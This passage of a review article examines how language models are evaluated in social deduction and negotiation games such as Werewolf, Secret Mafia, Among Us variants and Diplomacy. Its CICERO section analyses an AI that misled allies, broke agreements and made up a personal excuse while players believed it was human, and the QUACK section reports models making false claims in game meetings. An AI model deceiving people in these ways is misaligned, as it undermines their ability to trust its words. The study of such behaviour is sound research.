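4. Find an equilibrium of this game, which is a set of probabilities for the different combinations of role, A and B.
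5. Rate each model by its average margin against the pairs of role and opponent drawn from that equilibrium.

The role player's reward is the important design choice: it earns the gap between two models' win rates in the role it picks. If A wins 60% of its games as Seer and B wins 50%, picking Seer earns 10 points, but if both win 55% as Doctor, picking Doctor earns nothing. The equilibrium therefore gives more weight to roles in which models differ, however many seats those roles have, so playing werewolf well can count for more than a quarter of the rating.

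The fourth step uses a correlated equilibrium. A hypothetical referee draws a role and two models at random and tells each player only their own part. The referee's probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player could do better on average by ignoring the instruction. Many such equilibria usually exist, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one whose probabilities are most evenly spread. They avoid the more familiar Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently, because it might concentrate on a single role and make the ranking depend on noise in that role's results.

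Liu and colleagues point out that spreading weight evenly makes an option's share depend on how many copies of the other options exist. If two exact copies of B are added to a choice between A and B, the most even distribution gives A a quarter of the weight instead of half, although the copies add nothing new to the game. Liu and colleagues fix this with a modified entropy that treats copies as one option.

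Before solving the game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also allow for uncertainty by replacing each comparison of win rates with the probability that model A's rate would exceed model B's if both were drawn from bell curves around the measured values. They give each curve a width of √(*v*(1 − *v*)), where *v* is the measured win rate. This is the spread of a single game's result, and it doesn't shrink as games accumulate. If their software uses the formula in that form, win rates of 60% and 50% become a 56% chance that the first model is better, even after thousands of games. The ratings would then be small by construction, and a gap between two ratings is not a gap in win rate.

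### The ratings

The published ratings come from 31,472 games among eight models. The intervals come from drawing 1,000 new samples of those games, with repeats allowed, and recomputing everything each time.

| Model | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
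| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (0 to 0) |

Almost every rating is negative because Liu and colleagues define a rating as what a player would gain by always choosing one option instead of following the equilibrium. Nobody can gain by leaving an equilibrium, so the best option scores about zero and the others score lower.

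Less than seven points separate first from last, and several adjacent models are too close to rank reliably. The intervals for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap heavily, and the two Grok models are practically tied.

The more elaborate method ranks the eight models in the same order as Elo and two voting-style methods that the researchers also tried, one of which counts how many rivals each model beats. Unlike those methods, it also breaks down the results by role. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lowered their team's chances when they played the Seer, perhaps because they struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion.

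The agreement probably depends heavily on the number of games. In the full data, no three models form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Random samples of only 1,000 games contained about two such cycles each. Many studies of language models in these games use fewer than 1,000 games, which makes their rankings less certain.

The researchers tried to rank pairs of models by how well they work together, but even with 31,472 games, nearly half of the comparisons between pairs had no data. They had more success measuring how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another in the same role. Gemini 3 Pro raised the team's win rate whichever model it replaced.

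Under all of these methods, the ratings still depend on which models play. The win rates in step 1 come from games with and against these eight models, so adding a ninth that accepts every claim other players make would raise every model's win rate as a werewolf, and might raise some more than others.

### Why survival and voting scores didn't help

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried several direct measures of behaviour but rejected them as stand-ins for overall performance, even though wins depend on much besides skill.

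The survival rate of key roles, such as the Seer and the werewolves, was near 50% for most models. This measure also penalises good play, because a team sometimes wins by sacrificing an important member. Precision in identifying opponents was about 65% for every model, and voting success scores were all close to the maximum. The researchers explain that players agree on a target during the discussion and then vote together, so the vote mostly reflects the group's decision. A player who has worked out who the werewolf is may still vote with the crowd to avoid attention. The margin and speed of victory also hardly varied between models.

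These results are a good reason not to rank models by such scores. They don't show that the underlying skills are equal, since a vote may not reflect what a player believed.

### Winning because other players fail

A win rate also depends on whether the other players manage to play at all. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games. One was Secret Mafia, a six-player game similar to Werewolf, with two mafia members, a Doctor, a Detective and two villagers.

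The roles are more lopsided here than in Game Arena. After the first night, two mafia members face three others, and the mafia would then win 13/15 of games (87%) if votes were random, ignoring the Doctor and the Detective. One team reported that its agent won 88–96% of games as mafia, which is only slightly better than chance and therefore weak evidence that the agent lies well. The same team's improvement in village win rate is much more impressive, from 16%, close to the 13% expected from random votes, to 60%.

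Errors distorted the results further. An agent makes an error when its reply isn't a legal action, for example when the Doctor tries to protect someone who is already dead. The game software quietly corrects some errors and allows a retry after others, but a repeated failure can be fatal and end the game. In the final stage, 444 of the 882 Secret Mafia games (50.3%) contained at least one error. The three leaders in the division for small models, those with fewer than nine billion parameters, had these records:

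| Team | Games | No errors by anyone | Own error | Opponent's error | Ended by opponent's fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 1 | 4 | 129 | 61 |
| Tungsten | 132 | 1 | 10 | 131 | 63 |
| Odyssean | 106 | 1 | 0 | 105 | 46 |

Nearly half of the leaders' games ended because another agent made an error. Games that stopped early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, so agents had little time for deception or deduction. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking mostly reflects surviving other agents' errors. Avoiding illegal moves is a real skill, and it partly depends on keeping track of who is alive, but it isn't the skill a social deduction leaderboard is meant to measure. Counting only error-free games wouldn't fix the ranking, because each leader played only one such game.

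Wang and colleagues propose checking other competitions for the share of games with an error and for how far broken games get, as a fraction of their expected length. They advise reading a high rank as robustness to other players' failures when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical broken game stops before the halfway point, as happens in Secret Mafia.

The first check works only if the software records errors accurately. The competition's version of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, had an error rate of zero. But the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate", so an agent that produced nonsense would have appeared to be cooperating.

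The choice of score also mattered. The competition used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Leading agents in the small-model division had positive TrueSkill ratings even though their wins and losses were nearly equal. Agents in the open division, which had no size limit, had more total wins but lower ratings. Because the two divisions had different opponents, neither wins nor ratings can be used to compare agents across them.

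Arya, Anish and Ranjan (2026), in *Revac*, describe the agent that won the open division with a rating of 13.9. They credit its memory of who had accused and defended whom, and a component that chose a tone of voice for each message. The error counts above come from the other division, so they don't refute this explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. On 13 test cases of the agent's reasoning, adding the tone component raised scores with one underlying language model and slightly lowered them with two others. Those cases didn't test persuasion, and the paper reports no matched games with the component switched off. The agent's win therefore doesn't show which part of it was responsible.

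Wang and colleagues released a fixed set of opponents to make later results comparable. A new agent plays 96 games of Secret Mafia against four of the better small-model entries, whose ratings stay frozen, and the results include its win rate in each role and a count of every player's errors. Scores no longer depend on who else entered that month, but they are still imprecise. If the agent plays mafia in a third of the games, a 50% win rate in that role is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. Fixed opponents also give developers a reason to tune their agents to those opponents' weaknesses, and agents trained to deceive can depend heavily on the opponent they trained against.

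## Whether winning shows social intelligence

A win rate needs interpreting even when the rules are fair and nobody makes an illegal move. Researchers who test models on these games often say they are measuring social intelligence. He et al. follow the psychologists John Kihlstrom and Nancy Cantor, who describe social intelligence as social knowledge combined with strategies for applying it. This definition is too broad to test directly, so studies usually break it into narrower skills.

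In these benchmarks, "social intelligence" mostly refers to four abilities. Social reading means inferring other players' hidden roles, beliefs or next moves from what they say and do. Social influence means changing other players' beliefs, votes or moves through communication. Secret keeping means withholding information from players who would use it against you, and coordination means acting on a shared plan with teammates. In Werewolf, werewolves depend mostly on influence and secret keeping, while villagers depend mostly on reading and coordination. A win doesn't show which of these abilities, if any, a team used.

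### How to test the claim

Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Two basic checks are whether the score agrees with other measures of the same ability and whether it differs from measures of other abilities. If a maths test written in difficult English ranks pupils in the same order as a reading test, it may be measuring reading.

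He and colleagues collected the data for both checks with SOCIALGYM. They ran 4,588 matches across 22 games among ten models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and seven open Gemma and Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The games include matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, economic games, bluffing games, six hidden-role games, and two alliance games. In the hidden-role games, one model fills every seat on one team and a different model fills every seat on the other. This keeps a weak model from winning because of strong teammates, but it also makes the score depend on how well a model works with copies of itself. Each model gets separate Elo ratings for the majority side and the hidden side.

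The researchers then compared the models' ranking in the hidden-role games with their rankings on six outside tests. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Outside test | What it tests | Correlation with hidden-role Elo |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 0.81 |
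| GPQA | General knowledge and reasoning | 0.76 |
| ToMBench | Theory of mind | 0.90 |
| FANToM | Theory of mind | 0.87 |
| ConfAIde | Privacy | 0.09 |
| PrivacyLens | Privacy | 0.32 |

Theory-of-mind tests measure how well a model can tell what characters in a story or conversation know and believe, a skill close to reading people in social situations. Models' results on the hidden-role games agree well with their results on these tests, so the games pass the first check. The games do less well on the second check because the results agree almost as well with those on tests of general knowledge. A model might therefore win simply because it is more capable at everything.

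We can use the published scores for a further calculation that He and colleagues don't report. ToMBench and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.83 across these ten models. Hidden-role Elo still correlates with ToMBench at about 0.71 after we control for the MMLU-Pro ranking, but its correlation with MMLU-Pro falls from 0.81 to about 0.24 after we control for ToMBench. This suggests that performance in the games tracks theory of mind more closely than general knowledge.

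### What ten models can establish

Ten models is a small sample. If they were a random sample, a correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.6 and 0.98, and a correlation of 0.81 with a true value between about 0.35 and 0.95. These ranges overlap too much to tell from the table which kind of test the games resemble more. The 0.71 calculated above is even less certain, with a range from just above zero to more than 0.9.

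The models aren't a random sample either. They come from three developers. Six have hidden-role ratings of 1026 or above, and the other four, which all have four billion parameters or fewer, are rated 917 or below. Any test on which very small models do badly will correlate with these ratings, whatever it measures.

The results suggest that hidden-role ratings are probably related to scores on theory-of-mind tests. They can't show whether this holds among the strongest models, which differ much less in general ability. They also can't show that a model with a high rating would handle people well, since no humans took part.

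The low privacy correlations are also weak evidence. Nine of the ten models score between 93% and 99% on PrivacyLens, so their order depends on tiny differences. ConfAIde counts any mention of the secret's owner as a leak, even if the model mentions them only to explain how it would protect them.

### Keeping a secret and winning

He and colleagues also measured secret keeping directly, by checking whether players said a secret word. In Chameleon, everyone except one player knows the word. Each player gives a clue meant to show that they know the word without revealing it, and then the group discusses who the Chameleon is. Across the ten models, keeping the word out of the clues correlates at 0.85 with FANToM and 0.76 with PrivacyLens, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with the two general knowledge tests. Keeping a secret therefore seems to be a partly separate ability from winning, though the evidence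 again comes from ten models.

The strongest models don't keep secrets reliably. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue, but they named it in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively, while explaining during the discussion why somebody's clue looked suspicious. A caught Chameleon can still guess the word, and did so correctly in 63% of games after such a leak, compared with 15% when nobody had named it. The prompt doesn't warn players that the Chameleon reads the discussion, so some leaks may come from misunderstanding the rules.

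### Taking the conversation away

To test whether players win by talking, which a correlation can't show, He and colleagues replayed 270 games of Werewolf without the discussion phase, keeping the same models in the same seats and roles. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without it. To check whether the models had simply lost a chance to think, the researchers then replaced each speaking turn with a private turn to reason in writing. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 22% of those games, so the benefit came from what the other players said.

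This is better evidence of social skill than any of the correlations, but the skill may be quite simple. Without discussion, the Seer can't tell anyone what it has learned. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, while the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would give. Much of the gain probably comes from one player reporting a fact and the others believing it. That takes coordination and some judgement about whom to trust, but it doesn't require spotting a liar from subtle hints.

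Direct measures of how well models read other players give mixed results. When playing for the village, GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its day votes for a werewolf, compared with 39% by chance. But nine of the ten models, including GPT-5-mini, had no reliable advantage over chance in at least one of the six hidden-role games.

### When the weakest model comes first

If winning reflected a single social ability, the same models should do well in most of the games. The hidden-role ranking correlates with the overall ranking at 0.96, but hidden-role games supply 43% of the matches behind the overall ranking. The correlation is 0.47 for the bluffing games and 0.04 for the two competitive economic games. He et al. compared random halves of the data and found that noise alone doesn't explain these differences.

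Qwen3-1.7B, which ranks last overall, comes first in three games. One is the Minority Game, where players try to choose the less popular option and no strategy does much better than choosing at random. Another is Sheriff of Nottingham, where merchants may smuggle goods and bribe the sheriff not to inspect their bags. Qwen3-1.7B hardly ever smuggles, and as sheriff it inspects 84% of the bags that come with a bribe. GPT-5-mini inspects 20% of them and takes the bribe for the rest, even though a successful smuggler gains more from the deal than the sheriff does.

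The third is Insider, in which players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. One player, the Insider, already knows the word and has to steer the group towards it without being noticed. Only 16% of Qwen3-1.7B's questions get a "yes", so the Insider usually has to say the word itself, which reveals its role. The model's poor questions therefore help its majority side catch the Insider, which it does in 76% of the games where the group finds the word. GPT-5-mini's majority side asks better questions and finds the word together, and it catches the Insider in only 26% of such games.

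A model's rating can also differ widely between the two sides of one game, which a single rating for the game would not show. In The Resistance, the game Avalon is based on, GPT-5-mini has the highest rating of the ten models on the majority side (1296) but only a middling one as a spy (1076). It does well on the majority side partly because only 43% of the teams it proposes as leader include a spy, compared with 79% for teams chosen at random. Qwen2.5-3B is rated much higher as a spy (1050) than on the majority side (603). Random players win about equally often on either side, so these gaps come from the models.

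*SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case of a win rate that reflects little social skill. In its game, which is similar to Among Us, models move around a grid and vote but can't talk. Impostors won about 92.7% of games, mostly because the crews navigated so badly that they ran out of time, even though the software suggested routes. The crews' votes hit an impostor 29.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random votes, so the impostors hardly needed to hide, and they had no way to persuade anyone. Shindo and colleagues note that settings such as how often an impostor may kill could also explain part of the imbalance.

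### Winning with false testimony

A team can also win while its members say many things that aren't true. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *QUACK*, using another game modelled on Among Us, where five crew members try to find one impostor. The game engine records where every player is throughout the game. GPT-5.5 splits what players say in meetings into separate claims, such as "I was in the storage room", and a program checks each one against the record. A person reviewed 200 of these claims and agreed with both the extraction and the program's verdict for 199.

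Three models played 270 games in total, and GPT-5.5 had the best record on the majority side, the crew, winning 81.1% of its 90 games. Yet 16.4% of its checkable claims about where it had been or whom it had seen contradicted the record of its own movements. Crew members rarely gain by lying about this, so most of these claims were probably mistakes. The model also made 12.1% of its accusations without support, meaning that it hadn't seen anything incriminating and nobody had named the suspect earlier in the meeting. This standard is generous because an accusation that merely repeats somebody else's baseless one counts as supported.

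Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate, with 11.5% false spatial claims and 9.6% unsupported accusations, but it won less often, at 74.4%. The difference is only six games, so it doesn't show that accuracy hurts. GPT-5.5 crews won 93.3% of games against an impostor played by Claude, with 19.1% false spatial claims and 16.2% unsupported accusations, but 76.7% against a copy of GPT-5.5, where those rates were 12.4% and 10.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because each pairing had only 30 games, but the crew didn't need accurate testimony to win.

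A model can make false claims and still win, partly because a false claim about a room may not change anybody's vote and partly because the crew can win on tasks alone. GPT-5.5 seems good at getting the right player ejected. When the impostor had told a lie that the record could expose, GPT-5.5's crews ejected the impostor 86.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for Claude's. But in a game with one impostor, ejecting that player wins the game, so this measure largely repeats the win rate. Yuan and colleagues conclude that basing statements on what happened is a separate ability from winning. Their data support this conclusion, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on what a model reports.

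### Comparing models with strong human players

Song and colleagues test models on decisions from televised Werewolf games instead of using the results of the models' own games. Annotators marked decisive moments, each involving the best player on the winning side. A model reads what was public at that moment and answers a question from that player's position, such as which story would best serve the werewolves. The correct answer, out of nine options, paraphrases what the player did, and the others are plausible but supposedly worse. Guessing would score 11%.

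The questions cover five skills: inferring roles, judging strategy, reasoning about deception, persuading, and weighing alternatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 72.0%, DeepSeek-R1 61.4% and GPT-5 60.3%, while eight of the fifteen models scored below 50%. Most models did much better at choosing persuasive statements than at inferring roles. GPT-5, for example, scored 79.5% on persuasion and 51.6% on role inference.

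A second part of the test compares the model's votes with the same player's votes and asks the model to name its opponents. DeepSeek-R1, second on the speech questions, identified opponents with 43.4% accuracy, one of the lowest results. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 61.6%. A win rate would combine these abilities into one number, so a persuasive model that misjudges other players could score the same as a quiet one that judges them accurately.

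The test has its own problems. Song and colleagues distrust team results as a measure of individual skill, but they take their standard of good play from winning teams. Those players probably played well, but another move might have been just as good, and the test would mark it wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped write the questions and the wrong answers, and then came first by more than ten points. Recognising a good argument among nine options is easier than producing one in a live discussion. All the games also come from a single television show.

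### The case for win rates

He and colleagues defend scoring by outcome because the game's rules decide who wins, which avoids the biases of model judges. Anyone with the game logs can recompute a win rate. The SOCIALGYM ratings are also stable, since a random fifth of the games produces nearly the same overall ranking as the full set, with a correlation of 0.94.

They also report that game outcomes agree with the scores of a language model judge. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, read every game and scored each player on seven qualities, including believability, secret keeping, and whether the player achieved their goal. When two players in a competitive game had different results, the one with the better result had the higher average score in 92.5% of 15,501 comparisons, counting tied scores as half.

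That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge could see who had won, and one of its seven scores was for achieving the goal, which in these games largely means winning. Without that score, agreement falls to 81.0% (chance is 50%). Even this may be too high, because a judge that knows the result may rate everything the winner said more highly. A fairer test would use transcripts that stop before the ending. The argument is also somewhat inconsistent, because if model judges are too biased to replace win rates, agreement with one of them can't do much to validate win rates.

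An objective result is better than an unreliable opinion, as the defenders argue, but it only shows who won. Qwen3-1.7B's wins in Insider are objective too, and they come from asking bad questions. Win rates are most informative when researchers report them separately for each side and alongside direct measures of behaviour. For example, GPT-5-mini's 96% win rate as a village is stronger evidence of social ability because it votes for werewolves far more often than chance would predict and loses most of its advantage when nobody can speak.

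## CICERO and later Diplomacy agents

Diplomacy provides more evidence of how a player won than most games do, because researchers can compare a player's promises with the orders they then gave. Researchers have examined CICERO, a program Meta presented in 2022, especially closely. Its developers described it as largely honest, while critics called it an expert liar. A later team concluded that it deceived and persuaded less than its human opponents did.

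### How CICERO chose its words and its orders

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with two main parts, a language model that wrote the messages and a separate planner that chose the orders. In the later harnesses, a single chatbot does both.

CICERO's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It trained first on internet text and then on 40,408 human games from the site webDiplomacy, which included almost 13 million messages. It used the conversation so far, the board and the recent orders to predict the next message a human would send. Imitation alone would have produced plausible Diplomacy messages with no particular connection to what CICERO was about to do.

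The developers tied CICERO's messages to its plans through what they called intents, which are sets of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. If the intent has CICERO moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" A different intent in the same position leads to a different message.

To train the model this way, the developers had to label millions of old human messages with intents. They couldn't use the orders that players eventually gave, because players lie and change their minds. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team instead trained another model to predict orders from conversations, after removing the 5% of turns in which a player seemed most likely to have lied. To find those turns, they calculated how likely someone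 was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They also ended each conversation with invented messages in which both players confirmed their orders. For 97% of 194 test messages, the predicted orders included the ones the message described, up from 77% for the simplest version.

CICERO's language model learned from all players' messages, including the liars'. Park and colleagues write that Meta trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of the data, but that subset trained only the model that labeled each message with the orders it implied. A lie's label matched its words instead of the liar's real orders, so the language model learned to write messages that matched whatever plan it received. CICERO's honesty therefore depended on the developers giving it the real plan, which they did.

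The planner had to predict what six other people would do. A pure imitation of human play made too many mistakes, while an earlier agent that had learned only by playing itself did badly in games with several humans, because it didn't follow their conventions. The developers' method, piKL, mixes the two. It assumes that each player maximises

expected score − λ × distance from human-like play

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the player's policy with one that imitates what humans do after the same conversation. A large λ predicts a typical human, and a small λ predicts a player who cares mostly about the score. The program adjusts each player's predicted policy in response to the others, over and over, and then picks the orders for CICERO with the highest value of

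expected score + 0.003 × log(probability that a human would give these orders after this conversation)

The expected scores came from reinforcement learning in games that CICERO played against itself without messages. Meta therefore used game results to train the part of CICERO that judged board positions, but never rewarded the language model for winning.

Each time CICERO sent or received a message, the planner could revise the plan. For the recipient's half of the intent, it chose the orders that were best for CICERO among those the recipient was likely to accept. The language model then wrote candidate messages, and several filters removed the bad ones. Sixteen classifiers for detecting nonsense together rejected 53% of messages in CICERO's league games. Another filter was meant to remove messages that contradicted the planned orders. In a test with only 20 contradictions, it caught 65%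 of them but also rejected 24% of the other messages.

Another filter estimated how each candidate message would change the recipient's orders and, as a result, CICERO's score. If the estimated scores differed enough, it dropped the three worst of eight messages. This was meant to stop CICERO from telling a neighbour which of the neighbour's territories it was about to attack. The estimated score therefore affected what CICERO said, even though the language model was not trained on wins.

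### Results against people

CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Games ended after the in-game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring. CICERO averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game, 21-participant tournament within the league.

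Bakhtin and colleagues stress that CICERO scored more than double the human average, but every point CICERO gains lowers that average because the seven players share a fixed number of points. An even share is 14.3%, and CICERO scored about 1.8 times that, which is still a strong result over 40 games. The short turns probably helped, because people had little time to question odd messages. The researchers say that longer negotiations would be a harder test.

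The players didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. The site tells users that it takes part in AI research, but Meta gave no warning for these games. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In earlier games without messages, some people had tried to identify the program to attack it. Meta told the participants afterwards. Nobody accused CICERO of being an AI during a game, although one player mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game had ended.

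### The dispute over its honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled CICERO's messages so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues quote Mike Lewis, one of the developers, as saying in 2022 that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab", but after reading the game transcripts they concluded that neither claim was true.

The two sides are partly using different standards. Three distinct standards are whether a player meant a promise when making it, whether they kept it, and whether their conduct as a whole misled anyone.

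Meta designed CICERO to be sincere, meaning that its messages should match its plan at the time it wrote them. Before any filtering, experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents. But if a new message or calculation later made other orders look better, CICERO gave those orders instead. It might write to the ally again, but the system did not require it to tell the ally about the change.

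Only the small second term in the formula for choosing orders favoured CICERO keeping its word. Suppose that, after a friendly conversation, the imitation model assigns a 50% chance to the promised orders and a 1% chance to a stab. The term then favours the promise by 0.003 × ln(50), or about 0.012, so CICERO would stab its ally if that raised its expected share of the points by more than 1.2 percentage points.

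CICERO's promises about later turns relied even less on its own planning. The planner worked out orders for the current turn only, and a model that imitated human plans supplied the rest of the intent. A promise to leave a neighbour alone next year was therefore a guess at what a human player in CICERO's position would be planning.

The table applies the three standards to the examples that Park and colleagues give.

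| What CICERO said | Sincere when said | Kept later | Not misleading overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would defend England in the North Sea | Probably fails | Apparently fails | Fails |
| It agreed to a demilitarised zone with England | May pass | Fails | Probably fails |
| It agreed not to attack Russia | May pass | Fails | Unclear |
| It had been on the phone with its girlfriend | Fails | Not a promise | Fails |

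In the first example, CICERO was playing France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't just have changed its mind, since it made the plan with Germany before it reassured England. That would be hard to dispute with a human player, but CICERO could revise its plan after every message, so it may have switched to supporting England and then back. In the league, separate machines also ran its conversations with each rival, and each machine's record of the other conversations could be slightly out of date. The order of the messages makes a planned deception likely, but CICERO's plan at the time it wrote to England would be better evidence. England was misled in either case, and CICERO finished the game with more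 than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

The demilitarised zone comes from the same game. CICERO agreed to it and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. The agreement may well have matched CICERO's plan at the time. The case against CICERO is that England apparently still believed in the zone after the plan changed.

In another game CICERO, as Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. The language model that wrote this reply was given only the chosen orders, not the calculation behind them, and it produced the kind of reason a person might give. The reason could still have been correct, because the planner did estimate how likely Russia was to attack.

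When a player asked CICERO where it had been after its servers were down for ten minutes, it used a girlfriend as an excuse. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because players often chat about such things and it had no facts of its own to offer. The team blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to reduce this, but the excuse still got through. It looks more like imitation than a tactic, though it did support the false impression that CICERO was a person, which Meta had created by not telling the players otherwise.

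Meta's description of CICERO as "largely honest" is reasonable if it refers to sincerity about the current turn. It doesn't cover whether CICERO kept its promises or the overall impression it left on an ally. The claim that CICERO would never intentionally backstab is harder to defend, because the planner took the conversation into account and chose the stab anyway. But a few selected exchanges don't justify calling CICERO an "expert liar". They prove that it misled people, but not how often, or whether it did so more than a human would.

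### How often it broke its word

Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the moves that Diplomacy players promised and requested in messages with the orders players submitted. To extract these moves, they trained a parser to identify which unit would do what in a message such as "I will support you there". For the training data, annotators translated 8,878 utterances from human games into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom.

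Measuring persuasion also required knowing what players had planned before anyone spoke. CICERO's plans were already in its logs, and the human players entered theirs before each round of negotiation. The human players also marked whether each message they sent was a lie and whether they suspected each message they received was one.

In each of 24 games, two to four people played with copies of CICERO in the other seats. CICERO won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Supply centres give a fairer comparison. As Austria, CICERO finished with an average of 7.9 centres and humans with 1.0. As Italy, which needs careful coordination of armies and fleets, CICERO averaged 4.1 and humans 3.9.

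| Sender and recipient | Messages with a detected broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Human to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this count, CICERO broke commitments less often than people did. But only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed about 30% of the real ones. With only 53 flagged messages from CICERO to humans and 35 between humans, the difference isn't very reliable. The program also checks only commitments to specific moves, so it missed a lie by a human playing Italy who agreed to an alliance with Turkey. Most of the agreements that Park and colleagues complain about were of this looser kind, so a low rate of broken commitments to specific moves doesn't refute their complaint.

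Human players suspected CICERO more than the count of lies would justify. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. Their suspicions were not very accurate. In conversations between humans, senders admitted to 45 lies. Recipients marked 162 messages as lies, but only five of those were among the 45.

People also lied more to CICERO than to each other. The study reports 273 deliberate lies to CICERO and 45 to other people, and divides both by all the messages that humans sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. But people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller gap but still a clear one. The researchers suggest that people expected CICERO not to hold a grudge. That expectation was reasonable, because CICERO's developers say it didn't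 model how its messages would affect relationships over the course of a game.

### Tactics or talk

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO won mainly through tactics, partly on the evidence that it was less persuasive than the human players. CICERO and the humans made suggestions at about the same rate, in around 8% of messages, but people were twice as likely to follow a suggestion from another person as one from CICERO. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew that a program was taking part, and by the end of a game they were good at identifying it. They may have ignored CICERO's suggestions because they came from a machine, and they might also have ignored a person they believed was a machine.

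The researchers also ran 180 games in which CICERO filled all seven seats, but only three copies in each game could send messages. Some of these copies used ordinary language, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old human games. Messages about moves worked best, adding 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

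This shows that what CICERO said made little difference to other copies of CICERO, but it is weaker evidence about games with people. Brown and colleagues had found something similar in their own simulations, where talking more to CICERO hardly affected the outcome. Against simpler agents that imitated human players, however, silent programs did badly even if their tactics were excellent. Sending these agents more messages helped, though the content had no visible effect, because the agents had learned that players who chat a lot tend to be friends.

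In the league itself, CICERO's final orders supported other players' units more effectively than the orders it had planned before any conversation, though pairs of humans still coordinated better. Conversation therefore helped CICERO, mainly with particular moves. Its large advantage seems to have come from choosing better orders, which it could do without being especially good at deceiving anyone.

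### Chatbots at the same board

CICERO needed data from human games, special training and a planner. By 2025, ordinary chatbots could finish a game without these, using a harness that Duffy and colleagues built. To compare models, they had each one play France in 20 games that ran to the game year 1925, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders. Devstral-Small, a small model, played all six opponents.

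Fixing the seat removes a lot of luck, but it also limits what we can conclude from the scores, because France was the easiest power in the experiments with CICERO and the opponents here were weak. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points (± 3.1), just ahead of Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 40.6 (± 3.7). Google's small Gemma-3-12b came last with 29.4 (± 1.0). The scores imply that the benchmark's formula counts years from 1900, so France gets 25 points for surviving to 1925, before any territory is counted. If Gemma survived every game, it ended with about four centres, one more than France starts with.

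Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Many of the valid ones achieved nothing because models often told their units to stay where they were. Mistral-Small did this with 58.9% of its orders, which fell to 24.1% after the researchers rewrote the prompt to tell the model to attack. A similar prompt raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine in ten. A low score in this benchmark may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model negotiates.

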